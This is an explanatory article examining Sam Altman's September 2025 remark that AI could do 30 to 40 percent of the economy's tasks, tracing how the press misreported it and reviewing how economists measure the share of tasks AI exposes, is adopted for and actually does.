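# Sam Altman's prediction that AI will do 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in the economy

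## What did Altman say, and when did he say it?

In September 2025 Sam Altman told the German news outlet Welt that he could easily imagine AI doing 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in today's economy "in the not very distant future". Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

Altman's remark takes up about eight seconds of a fifteen-minute interview. News outlets were still reporting it nine months later, by then with a misleading date, and several had misreported it as a forecast about jobs. It attracts attention because the head of a leading AI company gave a figure for how much of today's work the technology might take over, and economists can compare that figure with their own measurements. A fair comparison requires the exact words and the circumstances in which Altman spoke them.

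Jan Philipp Burgard, Welt's editor-in-chief, interviewed Altman. He did so for the Axel Springer Global Reporters Network, according to midian182's story for the technology site TechSpot, *Sam Altman predicts Artificial General Intelligence by 2030*. Axel Springer, the Berlin publisher that owns Welt, also ran the interview in other titles.

### The exchange

Burgard spoke German and Altman answered in English. According to the transcript of the video on Dailymotion, they began with superintelligence, which Burgard described as an AI smarter than humans in every respect. Altman said that GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, was "in many ways" already smarter than he was, but that it still failed at a lot of things people find easy. When Burgard asked for a year, Altman said that precise dates were difficult, but that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models that "are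 extraordinarily capable and do things that we ourselves cannot do".

The conversation then turned to work. Burgard said many experts expected whole occupations to disappear, from accountants to bank advisers, and asked Altman what percentage of today's jobs he thought would vanish in the foreseeable future.

Altman said he could "easily imagine a world where 30, 40% of the tasks" in the present economy "get done by AI in the not very distant future". He gave no percentage for jobs, and said he found it more useful to think about "the percentage of tasks, not the percentage of jobs". He expected jobs to change a lot over thirty years, but said jobs change all the time over such a period anyway. He recalled a statistic on how long the jobs in a society take to turn over, and said he expected the turnover to be faster now. The content of many jobs would change a great deal, he said, because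 AI would do parts of them much better and free people for other things. There would be entirely new jobs, and many existing ones "will entirely go away to be replaced by these new jobs", but he was more interested in how large a part of each person's daily tasks AI would do.

Burgard did not ask when, or what the number was based on. He moved on to Altman's son, born that year, and to what the boy should learn so that AI would not take his job in thirty years. (Altman's answer was "the meta skill of learning how to learn".)

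The wording is reliable. A second upload of the video, on Dailymotion, has its own transcript. Both transcripts contain obvious errors, such as "bankkeeper" for Burgard's bank adviser in the second, but they match word for word on the sentence with the figure. The American business magazine Fortune quoted the sentence the same way a day after the interview, except that it changed "30, 40%" to "30% to 40%".

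### What he left open

Altman expressed different degrees of confidence in those few minutes. He would "certainly say" that he'd be very surprised to be wrong about 2030, and he said new jobs would "of course" come. He was less firm about the share of tasks, saying that he could easily imagine a world in which AI did 30 to 40 percent of them. That is a claim about what is plausible, and a person can easily imagine several incompatible futures. Nearly everyone has called the remark a prediction, which is acceptable as long as readers don't infer a probability, since Altman didn't state one.

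He also named no year. The only possible time frame in that answer is the thirty years he began with, and he was talking about jobs then. "Not very distant" could mean three years or fifteen, which makes the remark hard to prove wrong.

Altman did not explain how he arrived at the figure, so no one can check it. He cited no study and no data on how OpenAI's customers use its products. He may have had such evidence in mind, but "30, 40%" sounds like an estimate made on the spot.

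Altman did not define a task or say which country's economy he meant. He also did not say whether a long task should count for more than a short one, or whether AI has "done" a task if a person has to check and fix the result. Within two sentences, he switched from the share of tasks in "everyone's job" to the share of tasks in the whole economy. AI can do a large share of the economy's tasks while doing almost none of the tasks in most people's jobs.

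Altman specified that he meant tasks that happen in the economy today. The figure therefore doesn't include work that people may invent later, once AI has taken over some of what they do now.

### Tasks and jobs

A task is one activity within a job, such as drafting a contract or lifting a patient. A job is the set of tasks that one employed person does. Burgard's accountant might enter invoices, reconcile the ledger with the bank statement, prepare a tax return, ring a client about a missing receipt and explain to the owner why the business is short of cash. If AI takes over the first two, it does 40 percent of the accountant's tasks by a simple count. The accountant still has a job, though a different one, and we can't tell from the 40 percent whether the firm will go on needing as many accountants.

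If ten people in an office do equal amounts of work, AI could do 40 percent of the office's tasks by doing 40 percent of each person's, which would change all ten jobs. It could also reach 40 percent by doing everything that four of them do and nothing that the other six do, which would eliminate four jobs. So a share of tasks can't be converted into a share of jobs without knowing how the tasks AI does are spread across people, and Altman said nothing about that.

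Altman had been distinguishing between tasks and jobs for some time. Fortune (2023) reported him telling an audience in India in June 2023 that the AI systems of the day were poor at "doing whole jobs" but very good at tasks, so a programmer would come to manage something like a team of extremely junior developers. He therefore didn't invent the distinction for Burgard, but it was convenient. Burgard had asked for a figure on jobs, the number that worries people, and Altman gave one for tasks instead. midian182 noticed at the time that he was less willing to put a figure on jobs.

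### The date

Burgard and Altman recorded the interview on 25 September 2025. Each of them says something in the video that identifies the day.

Altman was in Berlin to receive Axel Springer's annual award, which the company gave him at its headquarters there on 24 September 2025. In the interview, Burgard mentions that Altman had met the German chancellor "gestern" (yesterday). osna.fm's *Sam Altman Meets German Government Five Times Amid Digital Sovereignty Concerns*, which draws on the government's reply to a question from Green members of parliament, dates the meeting with Chancellor Friedrich Merz to 24 September. Altman also refers to an announcement "yesterday" with Microsoft and SAP, the German software company. OpenAI (2025) announced that partnership, a service for Germany's public sector, on 24 September. These two unrelated remarks point to an interview on Thursday 25 September.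 Fortune published its first story on Friday 26 September.

The confusion about June 2026 arose because Fortune republished the story on 21 June 2026, with the same headline and reporter's name but the new date at the top. The revised text, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), ends with a one-line note that a version had appeared on 26 September 2025, which readers may well miss. The link to the original story (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) now opens the June 2026 text. However, Fortune China (2025) reprinted the English original in November 2025, and its opening paragraphs match the September version.

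The two versions differ as follows.

| Passage | 26 September 2025 | 21 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence | Altman "has made his boldest prediction yet" | Altman "has made possible his boldest prediction yet" |
| Date of the interview | none | "in late 2025" |
| GPT-5 | "already smarter than he is" | removed |
| When surprising new models might come | "as soon as 2026" | "as soon as this year" |
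| Elon Musk's view, for comparison | AI will pass the smartest human "by next year" | AI and robots will make so many goods that money stops mattering |
| Five further data-centre sites | mentioned | removed |
| Altman's speech in Abilene, Texas | "this week" | "this week" |
| The 30 to 40 percent remark | quoted | quoted, unchanged |

Most of this is freshening. Fortune replaced the Musk paragraph with newer material and took out a boast about a model that was no longer new. The words "in late 2025" are an honest addition, and a reader who catches them will date the interview correctly. But Fortune left "this week" standing beside the Abilene speech, so that an event of September 2025 now seems to belong to June 2026, in an article whose other time references have moved forward. (The speech concerned Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank. It was Fortune that put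 the programme and the figure in one article; Altman did not connect them in the interview.)

In September 2025, Altman was looking at GPT-5 and guessing about systems that did not yet exist. Had he said the same thing in June 2026, after most of another year of fast progress, it would have been a more cautious prediction. *Sam Altman* (Mavrenko, 2026) blurred the date before Fortune did, placing the remark in "a recent Berlin interview" in February 2026, when it was more than four months old.

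### How the remark changed in the press

Some early coverage reported the figure accurately. Fortune quoted it in full, and midian182 kept both "tasks" and "the not very distant future". Within days, other coverage had replaced "tasks" with "jobs" and the open-ended timing with 2030.

Both errors can be traced to the interview. Burgard asked about "jobs", but Altman answered with a percentage of tasks, and a reporter who misses the change will report a percentage of jobs. The year 2030 came from Altman's earlier answer about extraordinarily capable models, roughly a minute and a half before he gave the figure. Fortune's text kept the two answers apart, but its headline may have contributed to the error about the date, because it was about AI surpassing human intelligence by 2030 and the sentence on tasks appeared some way below it.

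India TV's story confused tasks with jobs. In *AI could replace 40 per cent of jobs and reach superintelligence*, Nigam put jobs in the headline and gave 2030 as the deadline, but wrote further down that AI might not wipe out jobs entirely and would automate 30 to 40 percent of tasks. The Indian broadcaster NDTV made the same error in the body of its report, *GPT-5 Smarter Than Me* (2025), published on 29 September, which opened with the statement that AI "may replace up to 40 per cent of jobs". A day later, the site TechStory ran a similar headline on Singh's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could Replace 40% of Jobs by 2030* (2025). StartupTalky's *Sam Altman’s Bold Warning* later described the remark as a "30% to 40% job reduction" that people would see by 2030.

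Some reports made only one of the two mistakes. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI could replace 40% of human tasks* (2025) correctly referred to tasks, and even reported that Altman prefers to count them, but wrongly attached the 2030 deadline. Headlines also tended to give only the top of the range, 40 percent.

NDTV and Nigam both added that Altman had warned of, or at least acknowledged, a risk of mass layoffs, but he did neither in the interview. He came closest when he said that many existing jobs would go away entirely but that new ones would replace them.

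A smaller group of reports made Altman's prediction sound more reassuring than it was. Telecomlive's *AI will replace up to 40% of tasks, not humans* (2025) correctly applied the figure to tasks, but it also told readers that AI would not take over from people, which Altman had not promised. It misquoted him as well, changing "I can easily imagine" to the firmer "I think". Mavrenko, too, had him saying that AI would not replace human jobs completely. Readers of these reports would not learn that he expected many present jobs to vanish.

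NDTV reports that Altman said in the Berlin interview that AI already handles "around 1 per cent of tasks currently performed by humans", and that the share could reach 30 to 40 percent over the next few years. Neither transcript of the interview contains the 1 percent figure or the phrase "over the next few years", which would have given the forecast a starting point and something closer to a timetable. StartupTalky repeats the 1 percent figure without a source, and no source earlier than NDTV's story has turned up.

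Altman may have said something like the 1 percent line on another occasion. He also had a long conversation with Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive, for the first episode of a podcast (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*), and he spoke at the award ceremony. Nothing links the line to either. It seems at least as likely that somebody put quotation marks around a paraphrase, given how freely other outlets treated the rest of the answer. Unless the original turns up, the 1 percent figure isn't evidence of what Altman believes or of how much work AI was doing in 2025.

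## What does a share of the tasks in the economy mean?

Altman did not say which tasks his figure covers or what unit to use in adding them up. Labour economists have conventions for both. They have studied technology through tasks since 2003, when David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used the approach to explain how computers had changed American work. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) recounts their main finding that between 1960 and 1998 work shifted away from routine activities mostly within occupations. Because people kept the same job titles, counting only jobs would have missed most of the change.

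### The list of tasks

Nearly all of this research starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 short descriptions of things people do at work, each assigned to exactly one occupation. The list for massage therapists, for instance, includes giving massages, developing treatment plans, keeping treatment records and referring clients to other therapists. Researchers look up the list for a person's occupation and treat it as the content of that person's job.

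Each statement belongs to one occupation, so similar work appears many times in different words. The database therefore also groups the statements into about 2,000 broader activities, such as preparing research reports, which several occupations can share. Some studies report results for these activities and call them "tasks".

The Department of Labor also surveys people in each occupation. It asks whether a task is part of their job, how often they do it and how important it is, and publishes the answers for 911 occupations in *Task Ratings*. A task counts as "core" if at least 67 percent of respondents call it relevant and its average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5. The rest are "supplemental". The department doesn't ask how long a task takes, which makes it hard to estimate how much of the working day AI might take over.

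The list describes paid work in the United States. An economy with more farming or more factories would have a different mix of tasks.

### Counting tasks, hours or wages

The simplest way to calculate a share is to count the listed tasks that AI could do and divide by the total. This gives a barber's record-keeping the same weight as cutting hair. The result also depends on how finely the list divides the work. An occupation whose paperwork fills six entries will look more open to AI than one whose paperwork fills two. Across the economy, a simple count also gives a rare occupation as much weight as a common one.

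Hours are a better unit, but measuring them requires knowing how often a worker does each task and how long it takes each time. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, use only the frequencies. They convert the survey answers into yearly counts ("daily" becomes 260 and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080) and assume that every task within an occupation takes equally long. They acknowledge that this may give too little weight to long, infrequent tasks.

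Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the missing durations. They used a language model, GPT-5.2, to compare pairs of tasks in each occupation by how long they take on a single occasion. They then ranked the tasks and calculated durations that fit the ranking and add up to a seven-hour working day. As a check, 52 workers in five occupations ranked tasks from their own jobs. Their rankings agreed with the estimates moderately well, about as well as one worker's ranking agreed with the group's. This is a limited test for a method applied to 876 occupations, but the estimates suggest that frequency alone is a poor guide to time. Ranking tasks by frequency correlated significantly with ranking them by estimated time in only 131 of those occupations, and there the correlation was negative on average, with more frequent tasks tending to be quicker.

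Counting an occupation's tasks and measuring the time spent on them can lead to opposite conclusions about the occupation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared the two measures for tasks that a language model could greatly speed up, giving supplemental tasks half weight in the count.

| Occupation | Share of tasks AI could speed up | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
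| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | about 4% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Many of the tasks listed for massage therapists are paperwork, but they spend most of the day on massage. Actuaries have many tasks that AI can't help much with, such as testifying before public agencies, but they spend most of their time analysing statistics and calculating premiums.

Economists interested in the value of work use wages as weights instead. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates what the US spends on programming by multiplying each occupation's annual wage by its number of workers and the share of their time spent programming, then adding up the results. The wages come from official statistics. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), construction and extraction workers made up 4.1 percent of US employment in May 2025 and earned $65,360 on average,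 compared with $69,770 for all workers, so they accounted for about 3.8 percent of wages. One weakness of the method is that it values every hour in an occupation equally, so an hour of a surgeon's form-filling counts as much as an hour of surgery.

Weighting tasks by wages raises most estimates of how much work AI can help with, because that work tends to pay well. Bouquet and Sheffi found that software built on language models could speed up tasks that make up 42 percent of employment but 52 percent of the wage bill. Some measures are given only in wages. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), for example, reports the wage value of the work AI could technically perform, which is not comparable to a share of hours.

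Other researchers use weights that correspond to neither. *Working with AI* (2025), by Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft, weights activities by workers' importance ratings, on an exponential scale that spreads the top ratings far apart. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work, combines relevance, frequency and importance. But a task's importance can differ from the time it takes. A professor, for example, may spend much of the week on emails that matter little.

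Altman talked about the tasks "you do every day", which fits hours better than wages. Shares below are measured in hours unless otherwise noted.

### Four meanings of "done by AI"

The weakest meaning is that AI could do the task, or at least speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Economists call this exposure. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses a 2023 definition from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, under which a task is exposed if access to an AI system could at least halve the time it takes, at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose AI system is enough, 0.5 if it would take further software or integration, or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise.

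The 0.5 is a convention for how much credit to give today for software that doesn't exist yet, so no measurement can settle which value is right. When Mouchel and colleagues varied it from 0 to 1 and kept the 2023 task ratings the same, the number of Americans in occupations with an average score above one half rose from 5.5 million to 74.1 million.

A stricter meaning counts only the tasks where using AI would save money overall. The savings have to cover the cost of the AI, connecting it to a firm's systems and checking its output, which they may never do for a task that a small firm does twice a year. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that nearly 20 percent of US tasks are exposed to AI, but that AI could profitably perform only about 5 percent of all US tasks within ten years, as Walsh reports in *A new look at the economics of AI*.

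Adoption means that people actually use AI for a task. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the share of workers doing a task who use AI for it. Adoption can be far lower than exposure. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory, economists at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found no sign of anyone using Claude for it. The law, the pharmacy's software or the need for a person to verify each step can limit adoption. People also use AI for tasks that it speeds up only a little and that don't count as exposed.

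The strongest meaning is delegation, where AI does most or all of the task. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to improve one clause has adopted AI for drafting contracts but still does most of the drafting. If the lawyer sends it the terms and gets back a contract that needs only a read-through, AI has done most of the drafting. In ordinary English, tasks that "get done by AI" are delegated tasks. Altman also told Burgard that AI would free people to do other things, which it can only do by taking work off them.

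### A formula for the task share

Delegation comes in degrees, and some workers delegate while others doing the same task don't. A formula can combine all this into one number:

S = Σ (w × a × d)

S is the task share, the part of all work that AI does. For each task, w is its weight in all work, a is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it, and d is the fraction of the task that AI does for those workers. The Σ means multiplying these three numbers for each task and adding the results. Suppose drafting contracts takes 2 percent of all working hours, half the people who draft them use AI for it, and AI does 40 percent of the drafting for those people. Then drafting contracts adds 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.004 to S, or 0.4 percent of all work.

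The table shows an invented economy with five tasks. The column "Pays" shows whether a typical firm would profit from using AI for the task.

| Task | Hours (w) | Hourly wage | Exposed | Pays | Users (a) | AI's part (d) | w × a × d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports and letters | 20% | $35 | yes | yes | 50% | 30% | 3.00% |
| Keeping accounts | 15% | $25 | yes | no | 20% | 50% | 1.50% |
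| Writing software | 10% | $50 | yes | yes | 70% | 50% | 3.50% |
| Talking with customers | 25% | $25 | no | no | 10% | 10% | 0.25% |
| Driving, lifting and cleaning | 30% | $20 | no | no | 0% | 0% | 0.00% |

The three exposed tasks take up 45 percent of all hours. Using AI would be cost-effective for tasks that take up 30 percent. Multiplying w by a gives adoption, the share of working time spent on tasks for which the worker uses AI, which is 22.5 percent. S, the share of the work that AI does, is 8.25 percent. It would therefore be true to say both that AI can do 45 percent of the work in this economy and that it does about 8 percent.

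The results also depend on the weights. Three out of five tasks are exposed, which is 60 percent by count but 56 percent by wages. Weighting by wages raises S to just under 12 percent, because programmers are well paid and use AI heavily.

More users alone would not bring this economy into Altman's range. If everyone who writes reports, keeps accounts or writes software used AI, and it did the same share of their work as it does for current users, S would reach just under 19 percent. To reach 30 percent, AI would also have to do about two thirds of each of those three tasks, or become useful for the other two tasks.

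Bick and colleagues use nearly the same formula to work out what AI adds to productivity, but with the productivity gain, g, where the formula for S has d. If we measure AI's part of a task as the share of the time it saves, then d = g / (1 + g). For example, someone who works twice as fast with AI has a gain of 100 percent, so g is 1 and d is 0.5.

Under that conversion, Altman's figure isn't directly comparable with the shares reported in exposure studies. A task counts as exposed if AI could cut the time it takes by at least half, which corresponds to a d of at least 0.5. If 40 percent of all work were exposed, every worker used AI for it, and AI saved exactly half the time, S would be 20 percent. For S to reach Altman's 30 to 40 percent with the same savings, 60 to 80 percent of all work would have to be exposed, and every worker would have to use AI for it.

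Measuring d by time saved also accounts for the time people spend checking AI's work. If AI writes a whole report and its user spends as long correcting it as they would have spent writing it, AI has saved no time and d is zero. Zero seems the better answer to the question of how much human work AI takes over, though some people would object that AI still wrote the report.

Measuring a also requires care, because a survey of workers will miss tasks that AI does with no worker involved. When a firm replaces its telephone agents with an AI system, those agents can no longer report using it, and adoption among the agents who remain at other firms may not change. S is correct only if a is defined as the share of the task's original volume that passes through AI, and w is held at its original level. The survey error is small while AI mostly assists people, but it grows as people delegate more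 tasks to AI.

Massenkoff and McCrory's measure comes closest to S. They count a task if it is exposed and people use Claude for it at work often enough. They give it full weight where the use is fully automated and half weight where AI assists a person, then average the tasks, weighted by working time. However, their measure has no equivalent of a. Once a task passes a minimum number of uses, which Mouchel and colleagues put at about 0.0025 percent of Claude's traffic, it counts for everyone in the occupation, including those who have never tried AI. That can push the result well above S. On the other hand, the measure covers only Claude, so it misses what people do with other companies' models.

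### Work that is not on the list

Since Altman's figure covers only today's tasks, it has a fixed denominator, like a price index that follows the same basket of goods from year to year. Imagine an economy with 100 hours of work, in which AI comes to do 35 of them and people fill the freed time with new tasks that AI can't do. AI then does 35 percent of the original work, but 26 percent of all the work being done (35 hours out of 135). Both figures are correct, but Altman's prediction is about the first. A 2030 survey of how much AI does of people's jobs at that time would measure something different, and would probably give a lower number if people had moved to work that AI does badly.

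Statisticians are slow to add new work to the lists. O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* file contains 338 new or revised tasks that analysts have proposed for future surveys, compared with more than 18,000 existing tasks. The August 2026 release included new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to the database's *What's New?* (2026) page, and left the ratings for about 700 others unchanged. This slowness does little harm to a test of Altman's prediction, which would use the list as it stood in September 2025. A harder problem is that a task's content can change while its name stays the same. "Write software" may still be on the list in 2030 but consist mostly of telling AI systems what to build.

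AI also does things that nobody was paid to do before. A manager who used to listen to five customer calls a week can now have AI summarise all two thousand. Only five of those summaries replace work that someone used to do. The rest may be useful, but they add nothing to S. Private use doesn't count towards S either, though it is common. Bick and colleagues found that in May 2026 more than half of American adults under 65 used generative AI outside their jobs.

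For this reason, the amount of AI activity, whether in messages, users or computing power, is a poor measure of the share of existing tasks that AI does. A breakdown of what people use chatbots for is a poor measure too. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data are labeled "Edit written materials or documents", but by Bick and colleagues' count only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations whose task lists include it. Most of the people asking for edits are presumably doing something else, such as preparing a report or a legal brief, and the software that labels the conversations usually has no information about their occupation.

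### Which readings could be tested?

If Altman meant only that AI could speed up 30 to 40 percent of today's tasks, his remark was hardly a prediction. Mouchel and colleagues calculate that the ratings GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues in 2023 already give an average exposure score of 0.35 across all tasks. A better test would be to give AI systems samples of real work from a representative set of tasks and compare the time and quality with those of people working unaided. Even then, the tester would have to decide how to score tasks that need software nobody has built.

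Testing whether using AI would save money on 30 to 40 percent of tasks would require knowing, for each task, the wages saved and the cost of running the AI, fitting it into a firm's systems and checking its output. Firms hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it. The answer would also change whenever the price of AI fell.

Adoption is the easiest reading to test, because it takes only a large, repeated survey. Bick and colleagues already run one in the United States. They show each respondent the ten most important activities for their occupation and ask which they do and which they regularly use AI for. The survey leaves out activities below the top ten, doesn't record how many hours each one takes, and misses AI that people use without noticing, such as in a word processor. With added estimates of working time, such as those of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, researchers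 could state adoption as a share of hours.

Delegation is the reading that best fits Altman's words, but it is also the hardest to measure. A tester would need the same survey data, plus a value of d for each task. Workers can estimate how much time AI saves them, but their estimates may be wrong, and experiments that time people with and without AI cover only a few tasks. For work AI does with no person involved, the data would have to come from employers' records of how much of each task they handled before and after. The tester would also have to pick a country and a deadline. One testable version is that by the end of 2030, AI will do at least 30 percent of the work, measured in hours, that people in the United States were doing in September 2025.

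## How much of today's work does AI already do?

In the spring of 2026, AI was doing about 2 percent of the work in the United States, measured by the time it saved people. A more generous method gives about 7 percent. Both are rough estimates, because nobody directly measures the share of tasks that AI does. Researchers measure how many firms and workers use AI, which tasks they use it for, and how many hours it saves them. Their figures for the US range from 2 to 78 percent, and most are a poor guide to how much work AI does.

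### Firms that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Between mid-December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 percent said they had, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The trade news site TechInformed cites a Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that puts the share of businesses using AI at just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

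Older figures from the same survey are lower partly because the question was narrower. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services", so a firm whose staff used it only to draft emails could reasonably answer no. The bureau now asks about AI used in any business function.

These percentages count a bakery with six employees the same as a bank with sixty thousand. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses a longer set of questions that the bureau asked firms between November 2025 and January 2026. In that period 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. Of the firms using AI, 57 percent used it in three business functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing.

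The same paper reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 percent of firms, or 41 percent weighted by employment. Both numbers are higher than those for business functions, so some employees evidently use AI where the firm has not formally adopted it, and the person who fills in the form may not know about that use.

Senior executives give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census data with a November 2025 survey of business leaders, which put the share of the labour force working at firms that have adopted AI at 78 percent. According to TechInformed, the note's explanations for such gaps are that surveys differ in who answers and how the question is worded, respondents may disagree about how much use is enough to mention, and some may want to appear up to date.

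For Germany, where Altman gave the interview, I found figures on firms but no comparable ones on tasks. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), from the IWH, an economic research institute in Halle, reports on a 2025 survey of German employers called the IAB-Betriebspanel. Of those employers, 24 percent used generative AI, another 9 percent planned to introduce it, and 67 percent had no plans to. This doesn't show that German firms are ahead of American ones, because the two surveys differ in their questions and dates.

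In any of these surveys, a firm can count as an AI user if one person in marketing asked a chatbot for a slogan. Surveys of workers measure more directly how much AI is used in the work itself.

### Workers who use AI

The longest detailed series comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which Bick and colleagues run every quarter with about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that 45.2 percent of respondents with jobs answered yes to the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" in May 2026.

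The participants belong to a commercial online panel and receive a small payment for each survey, so they may be more comfortable with new software than the average worker. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official statistics on age, education, occupation and many other characteristics, but weighting can't fully correct for an interest in technology. However, the survey's figures for ChatGPT use are close to those from a survey that sampled people by postal address and included people without internet access.

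People who answer yes to that question may use AI constantly or only once a month. The share drops to 39 percent when the question covers only the past week. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* describes a separate survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026, in which half used AI at work, 28 percent used it at least a few times a week and 13 percent used it daily. Nearly half of those who used AI were therefore occasional users.

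Wording and sampling can matter even more than that. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) cites the Pew Research Center's October 2025 report that roughly one in five US workers used AI on the job. Bick and colleagues found 41 percent a month later, a gap too large for a few weeks of growth to explain.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, based its report on a survey of 2,021 adults that the polling company Ipsos ran from 3 to 5 March 2026. Ipsos recruits this panel by postal address, which reduces the bias from people volunteering to take part. Half of the adults had used AI in the past week. Among those who also had jobs, half used it at least as much for work as for private purposes, and 27 percent of that half said AI had replaced some of their existing tasks. If workers use AI about as often as other adults, around 7 percent of all workers would say this.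 In the same group, 21 percent had begun doing new tasks because of AI, but these don't count toward Altman's figure, which covers only tasks that existed when he spoke.

### Adoption task by task

In August 2025, a month before the Welt interview, Bick and colleagues began asking which tasks people use AI for. By May 2026, nearly 14,000 workers had answered over four rounds. On average, they said they did 4.7 of the ten activities listed for their occupation.

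Bick and colleagues describe the result as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI for their jobs. But only about 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate above 50 percent, and none reaches 70 percent. The highest rates are for reading documents to gather technical information (61 percent), preparing research reports (61 percent) and designing integrated computer systems (60 percent). None of the respondents who drive trucks to work sites, collect specimens from patients or present menus to customers used AI for those tasks.

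This pattern holds even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI. Some 81 percent of computer programmers use AI for at least part of their job, but they use it for different parts, and there is no single task for which nearly all of them use it.

Some of the gaps between exposure and adoption are very large. Bick and colleagues would expect 54 percent of receptionists and information clerks to use AI, based on the exposure ratings, but fewer than 8 percent do. For medical secretaries the figures are 61 and 17 percent. The researchers suspect that confidential records, compliance rules and standardised procedures hold these workers back. But 61 percent of construction equipment operators and 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers say they use AI, far more than the ratings imply. Bick and colleagues point to the freedom these workers have in how they do their jobs. That may be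 right, but the tables include any occupation with at least 20 respondents, and with samples that small a few strange results are likely by chance.

The task a person is doing explains only about 11 percent of the variation in AI use. Also accounting for who the worker is raises that to 44 percent, and age, sex, race and education explain little of the increase. Some people use AI for much more of their work than colleagues who do the same things.

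One reason could be that people learn to use AI on one task and then apply it to others. Workers who had used it for six months used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in the same occupation, but people who start early may also be keener. To address this, Bick and colleagues looked at workers whose other tasks are ones where AI is popular, and found that they were more likely to use it for a given task too. However, when the comparison is limited to people in the same detailed occupation, the estimate is too imprecise to be useful. If learning is the explanation, adoption should keep spreading for some time even if models don't improve.

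### How much of a task AI takes over

Adoption rates don't show how much of a task AI does. Epoch AI and Ipsos asked about this in a second survey, from 10 to 19 July 2026. They surveyed 1,103 employed adults, and the margin of error was 3 percentage points, or wider for questions that only some of them answered (Ipsos, 2026). The questions covered ten common knowledge-work tasks, so they left out most of what a nurse or a bricklayer does.

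Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20 percent of workers say AI now handles all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Workers count toward that figure even if they report only one such task out of ten. The share for any single task is much lower, and the highest is 7 percent of respondents, for data analysis.

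Epoch AI found that among people who do a given task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25 percent for maintaining records to 57 percent for designing computer systems or software. Some of these rates differ from those of Bick and colleagues. Epoch AI found 39 percent for reading work documents, while Bick and colleagues found 61 percent for reading documents to gather technical information. A higher rate is to be expected for the latter, because the activity is narrower and Bick and colleagues asked only people in occupations where it is among the ten most important activities. The use of an online panel whose members like technology could also explain part of the difference.

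AI rarely did most or all of a task. It did so for 10 percent of the people who design computer systems or software, and for fewer than 7 percent of the people who do any of the other nine tasks. Everyone else who used AI still did a substantial part of the task themselves.

Workers said tasks took less time than before in 37 percent of cases where AI did part of the task and 53 percent where it did most or all of it. A large part of AI use therefore saves no time that workers notice. About one in six tasks took longer, regardless of how much AI did. Checking and correcting AI's work may have used up the time it saved, or workers may have done the task more often or more thoroughly.

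Workers used 66 percent of AI's output with minor changes or none, though they left only 6 percent entirely untouched. They heavily reworked or mostly redid 5 percent. Light editing is weak evidence that AI does the work well, because Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between the amount of editing and the time saved, and people sometimes accept mediocre text that isn't worth improving.

### What the AI companies' records add

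AI companies can study what people type instead of relying on users' memories. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.7 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from 6 to 19 April 2026. Software removed personal details, separated work from private use, and matched the work to occupations and tasks in O*NET. Only 14 percent of the conversations in the Gemini app and Google's AI search were about work.

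Google found Gemini in use in 68 percent of occupations, which together account for 88 percent of US employment. In the median occupation with any recorded use, people used it for 21 percent of the listed tasks. Google counted a task once 25 people anywhere in the world had used Gemini for it in the sample, so the 21 percent is not the share of work AI does and can't be read as progress toward Altman's 30 to 40 percent. Reconciling a ledger would count in full even if 25 accountants did it with Gemini and a million others did it without. The 21 percent also leaves out the 29 percent of occupations in which no task reached the threshold.

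Iscenko and colleagues also tried to classify what people wanted from Gemini. In non-routine thinking work, such as design or testing hypotheses, people tried to have it do a task from start to finish in fewer than 10 percent of conversations. For routine office work, the share was more than a quarter, according to TechInformed. The analysis excludes paying business customers who build Gemini into their own software and people who use it inside Google's office programs. Excluding the business customers matters more here, because firms that automate a process usually do it through such software.

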